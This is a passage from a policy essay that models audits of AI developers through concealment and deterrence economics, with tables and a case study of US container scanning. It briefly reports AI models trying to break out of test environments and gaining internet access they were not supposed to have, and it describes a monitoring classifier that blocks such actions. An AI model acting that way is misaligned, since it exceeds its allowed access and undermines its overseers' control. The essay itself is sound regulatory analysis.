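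A higher inspection rate q makes both care and concealment more valuable to the firm. If the firm responds mainly by concealing more, inspections become less likely to detect a release, so it has less reason to be careful and care can fall. In the model, this happens when each additional unit of concealment cuts detection power by a larger proportion than the one before. A heavier penalty can also either raise or lower care. More thorough inspections always increase care, but only because Heyes assumes that concealment works less well against them. That assumption is plausible for an auditor who reads original logs instead of summaries, but less so for one who just spends longer reading the summaries.

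Suppose that concealment in the running example makes detection power d fall as the audit rate q rises, with d = 0.8 − 0.6q. The chance of being caught is then 0.8q − 0.6q², which peaks at an audit rate of 0.67.

| Audit rate | Detection power | Chance of being caught | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 8.1 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 13.3 |
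| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 10 |

Concealment raises the deterrence threshold from 0.25 to 0.33. A developer that gains 12 by violating complies when the audit rate is 0.67 but violates when an audit is certain. Accidental failures are also harder to find if the developer hides the records that would reveal them. When L is 1,000,000, the minimum uncaught harm from accidents is 73 with concealment and 20 without it.

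The formula is only an illustration, and Heyes's evidence for concealment is anecdotal. A firm could, for example, set up clean but useless areas of a plant to show inspectors, or buy land to keep remote sensors at a distance. An AI developer could give auditors a tidy test environment, delete logs early or move sensitive discussions to unrecorded calls. A regulator can limit such behaviour by requiring developers to keep certain logs and fining them as heavily for missing records as for violations.

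Heyes also predicts that some reforms will look better at first than they turn out to be. A firm can take more care immediately, but it may need years to switch to equipment that is harder to inspect. Software is easier to change than a chemical plant, so the early benefit could fade faster at an AI developer. An early fall in detected violations would be weak evidence for auditing more often, since either compliance or concealment would produce it.

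### What an audit costs besides the fee

The cost of an audit, c, should include any harm the audit causes. If each audit delays a safe model and deprives its users of benefits worth 2, c rises from 1 to 3. The regulator should then switch to full auditing when L reaches 37,500 instead of 12,500.

Audits can also leak secrets. In the public version of a risk report, Anthropic redacted text that could help people misuse its models or that would reveal commercially sensitive information, and said that some external reviewers would see the full text. Outside reviewers need this access, but each additional person with access adds some risk. If a leak would cause the same catastrophic loss L as an uncaught failure, an audit is worthwhile only when

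(dε − ℓ)L > c

where ℓ is the chance that the audit causes a leak. With the usual numbers, dε is 1 in 12,500. If the chance of a leak is higher than that, the audit does more harm than good however large L is. If it is half as high, the switch to full auditing comes at an L of 25,000. Reviewing sensitive material on the developer's premises, which the Illinois act allows the developer to require, reduces ℓ but may also reduce d.

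The developer's safety staff may have to spend weeks answering auditors' questions instead of preventing failures. If this raised ε by 50% at a developer that is always audited, the uncaught harm at an L of 1,000,000 would rise from 20 to 30. Auditing everyone would still be far better than auditing no one, unless the distraction multiplied failures by five.

### Targeting audits by risk

A regulator that can tell risky releases from safer ones can apply the all-or-none rule to each group separately. Suppose a fifth of releases have a failure rate of 1 in 2,500 and the rest have a rate of 1 in 40,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000. At an L of 10,000, auditing a risky release prevents an expected loss of 3.2, while auditing a safer one prevents only 0.2.

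| Policy | Average audit rate | Expected loss per release |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a random quarter of all releases | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Audit every release | 1 | 1.20 |
| Audit all risky releases and a random quarter of the others | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Targeting cuts the loss by about a third compared with the better of the two uniform policies. The regulator has to keep the random quarter because the deterrence threshold applies to every release that a developer could cut corners on. Random audits also let the regulator check whether the releases it considers safe are safe.

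When L is 1,000,000, auditing even a safer release prevents an expected loss of 20, so the regulator should audit every release. It can still use its risk ratings to decide how many times to audit each one. If auditors make independent errors, risky releases justify four audits each and safer releases justify two.

### The attempt to scan every cargo container

In 2007 the US Congress tried to replace targeting with full inspection. The U.S. Code section *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* already required customs officials to assess the risk of every incoming container and scan the risky ones. The 2007 law barred any container from entering the country unless it had been scanned by both an imaging machine and a radiation detector at a foreign port. The deadline was July 2012, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could extend it two years at a time.

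Congress set the goal without good information on its cost. Two years after the law passed, GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the customs agency had not compared the costs and benefits. An earlier analysis, *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005), had concluded that full scanning was cost-effective only if an attack was quite likely or would do great damage.

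CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, a 2016 report by the Congressional Budget Office, estimated the cost of several options over ten years.

| Option | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Image about 5% of containers, as at the time | $1.3 billion |
| Double the share imaged at US ports to 10% | $1–2 billion more |
| Image every container at all 74 US container ports | $4–8 billion more |
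| Scan and image every container at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion |
| Scan and image every container at all 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |

Full scanning at all foreign ports would cost $150 to $220 per container, at least five times the $30 used in the earlier smuggling example. The cost could roughly double if other countries demanded the same scanning for American exports. Imaging at US ports is much cheaper, but a bomb could go off in the port before anyone scanned it.

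These costs look less extreme beside the possible loss. If a bomb would do $3 trillion in damage and a scan finds it 80% of the time, scanning everything saves an average of $2.4 trillion per attempt. Spending $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year is then worthwhile if the chance of an attempt is above roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. But CBO's options leave out trucks, trains, tunnels, yachts and aircraft, which would become more attractive to a smuggler. If nine smugglers in ten took another route, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 100. The 80% detection rate is also doubtful, since the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) notes that readily available materials such as lead can hide a weapon from a radiation detector.

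Congestion was another obstacle. *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, 2011) simulated inspections using records of more than 900,000 container movements at two large terminals. With the equipment then in place, the slow, sensitive scans used for suspicious containers could cover at most 5% of US-bound containers at the smaller terminal and 1.5% at the larger one. A quick scan of every container, followed by a careful scan of the few that raised an alarm, could cover all traffic at about a tenth of the cost per container. However, the quick scan is less sensitive, and a container with a bomb that it misses would not get the careful scan.

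The mandate never took effect. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reports that Secretary Janet Napolitano postponed it in 2012 because it would hurt trade and many foreign ports lacked the space. In 2014 her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline again, according to Naylor Network. In a letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, Johnson called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. By 2024 the department was still issuing waivers. The National Academies put the share of containers inspected at a fraction of 1% at foreign ports and about 3% on arrival.

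Targeting also has gaps. When an industry body inspected 500 containers of a kind that inspectors don't usually check, it found that 55% broke safety regulations. This shows that people may know very little about the items a targeting system never selects. It doesn't show that the customs algorithm overlooks bombs, because the algorithm looks for smuggling and terrorism, not badly packed cargo.

### Measures that change something other than the audit rate

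Other measures can help when extra audits don't, because they change a different quantity in the model. In the next table, L is 1,000,000, ε is 0.0001 and the regulator already audits everyone, which leaves an uncaught harm of 20 from accidental failures.

| Measure | Quantity it changes | Effect on violations | Uncaught harm from accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | b, which a rejected developer loses | Largest gain deterred rises from 40 to 200 | 20 if the review is no better than an audit |
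| Continuous monitoring that raises d to 0.95 | d | Threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.21 | 5 |
| Lighter penalties for self-reporting | ε, if the developer reports and fixes failures | Small | 10 if developers report half of their failures |
| A bond of 50 | F, which even a poor developer can then pay | Keeps the threshold at 0.25 | 20 |
| Limits on dangerous activity that cut the harm by 90% | L | None, unless the limits also change b | 2 |

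Continuous monitoring can stop a failure within seconds, which no visiting auditor can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious) that checks whether models are trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Search Engine Journal reports that in tests, Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked every case from its October report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so planting new kinds of failure would give a better estimate of d.

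Self-reporting works best for faults that the developer has discovered and could hide. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) propose charging offenders who report themselves no more than the average penalty they would face if they kept quiet. At an audit rate of 0.25, that average is 10. Offenders then report, the incentive to obey the law stays the same, and the authority doesn't have to investigate anyone who has confessed. Audits remain necessary because without them the average penalty would be zero and nobody would pay anything to report. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) adds that people who report themselves don't spend money on concealment.

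In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender keeps its gain after reporting. A regulator that wants to prevent a catastrophe would stop the violation, so the developer would lose the gain. Suppose a developer gains 15 by violating and faces an expected penalty of 10 if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet is then worth 5, while reporting is worth less than zero if it brings even a small fine. The regulator would have to pay the developer more than 5 to report.

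An accidental fault brings no such gain. If it costs 4 to fix, and a developer caught hiding it in an audit must fix it and pay a fine of 50, hiding it costs an average of 0.2 × 54 = 10.8. Reporting it costs 4 plus any fine, so the developer will report it if that fine is below 6.8. If the regulator charges the full 50 even for reported faults, the developer will hide it. Self-reporting can't help with faults that the developer hasn't found, such as the two-month failure to notice the police tip.

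A bond is money that the developer deposits in advance and loses if an audit catches a violation. For the earlier developer that owned only 11, no audit rate could deter a violation that gained it more than 8.8. If investors fund a bond of 50, that limit rises to 40 again. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up the money costs 2.5 a year. Unlike liability insurance, a bond pays out before any disaster, but it does little about faults that the developer doesn't know it has.

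Limits on dangerous activity are the only measure in the table that reduces L directly. After finding the unintended actions it described in October, Anthropic extended an existing cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations until its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also gave up some public tests and moved others offline, so it now learns less about how its models behave on the real web. Limits need checking too, because in the four security incidents the model had internet access when it was supposed to have none.

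### Should AI models need approval before release?

Mandatory approval would require a developer to persuade an independent reviewer that a model met a public safety standard before releasing it, whereas developers can usually release a model unless someone finds a problem. Aircraft and medicines already need this kind of approval.

Requiring approval puts the review before public release, so a violation that the reviewer catches earns the developer nothing. It also gives each developer more reason to expect the other to comply. In the earlier example, even audits that were certain to happen could not deter two developers that each expected the other to violate. Supporters add that current state laws mostly require developers to disclose and follow their own safety plans, so a company could obey those laws and still release a model that its own safety team considers dangerous.

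One objection is that reviewers will hold back safe models. Suppose a review costs 1 and wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, at a cost to society of 400 each. The average cost of a review is then 21, and reviewing every release is worthwhile only if L is above about 262,500. This result depends heavily on how reviewers handle doubtful cases. If they briefly delay the release, at a cost of 20, instead of cancelling it, the average cost drops to 2 and the threshold falls to 25,000.

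A weak test undermines approval as well as random audits. If reviewers detect only 23% of dangerous failures, as one benchmark audit did with moderate cheating, they will approve the other 77%, and their approval may make the public less cautious. Supporters of approval reply that developers should have to produce good evidence of safety, and that uncertainty is a reason to withhold approval. This is a fair answer when a disaster would be irreversible, though it could keep many safe models off the market while the science is immature.

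Whether the rule survives could depend on review capacity. Twenty developers that each make 3.3 major releases a year would need 66 reviews a year. If each review occupies a team for a month, four teams can complete 48, and the backlog grows by 18 every year. The government would then be under pressure to waive the requirement, as it did for containers. Large developers might also welcome a complicated process that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and some work could move to countries without one. Approval before release also doesn't prevent accidents during training or during months of internal use.

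These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every model. Approval is easier to defend for the few models with the largest possible losses, for which even a review costing 21 would be worthwhile. The regulator could keep auditing less dangerous releases at random, as long as developers can't classify their own models.
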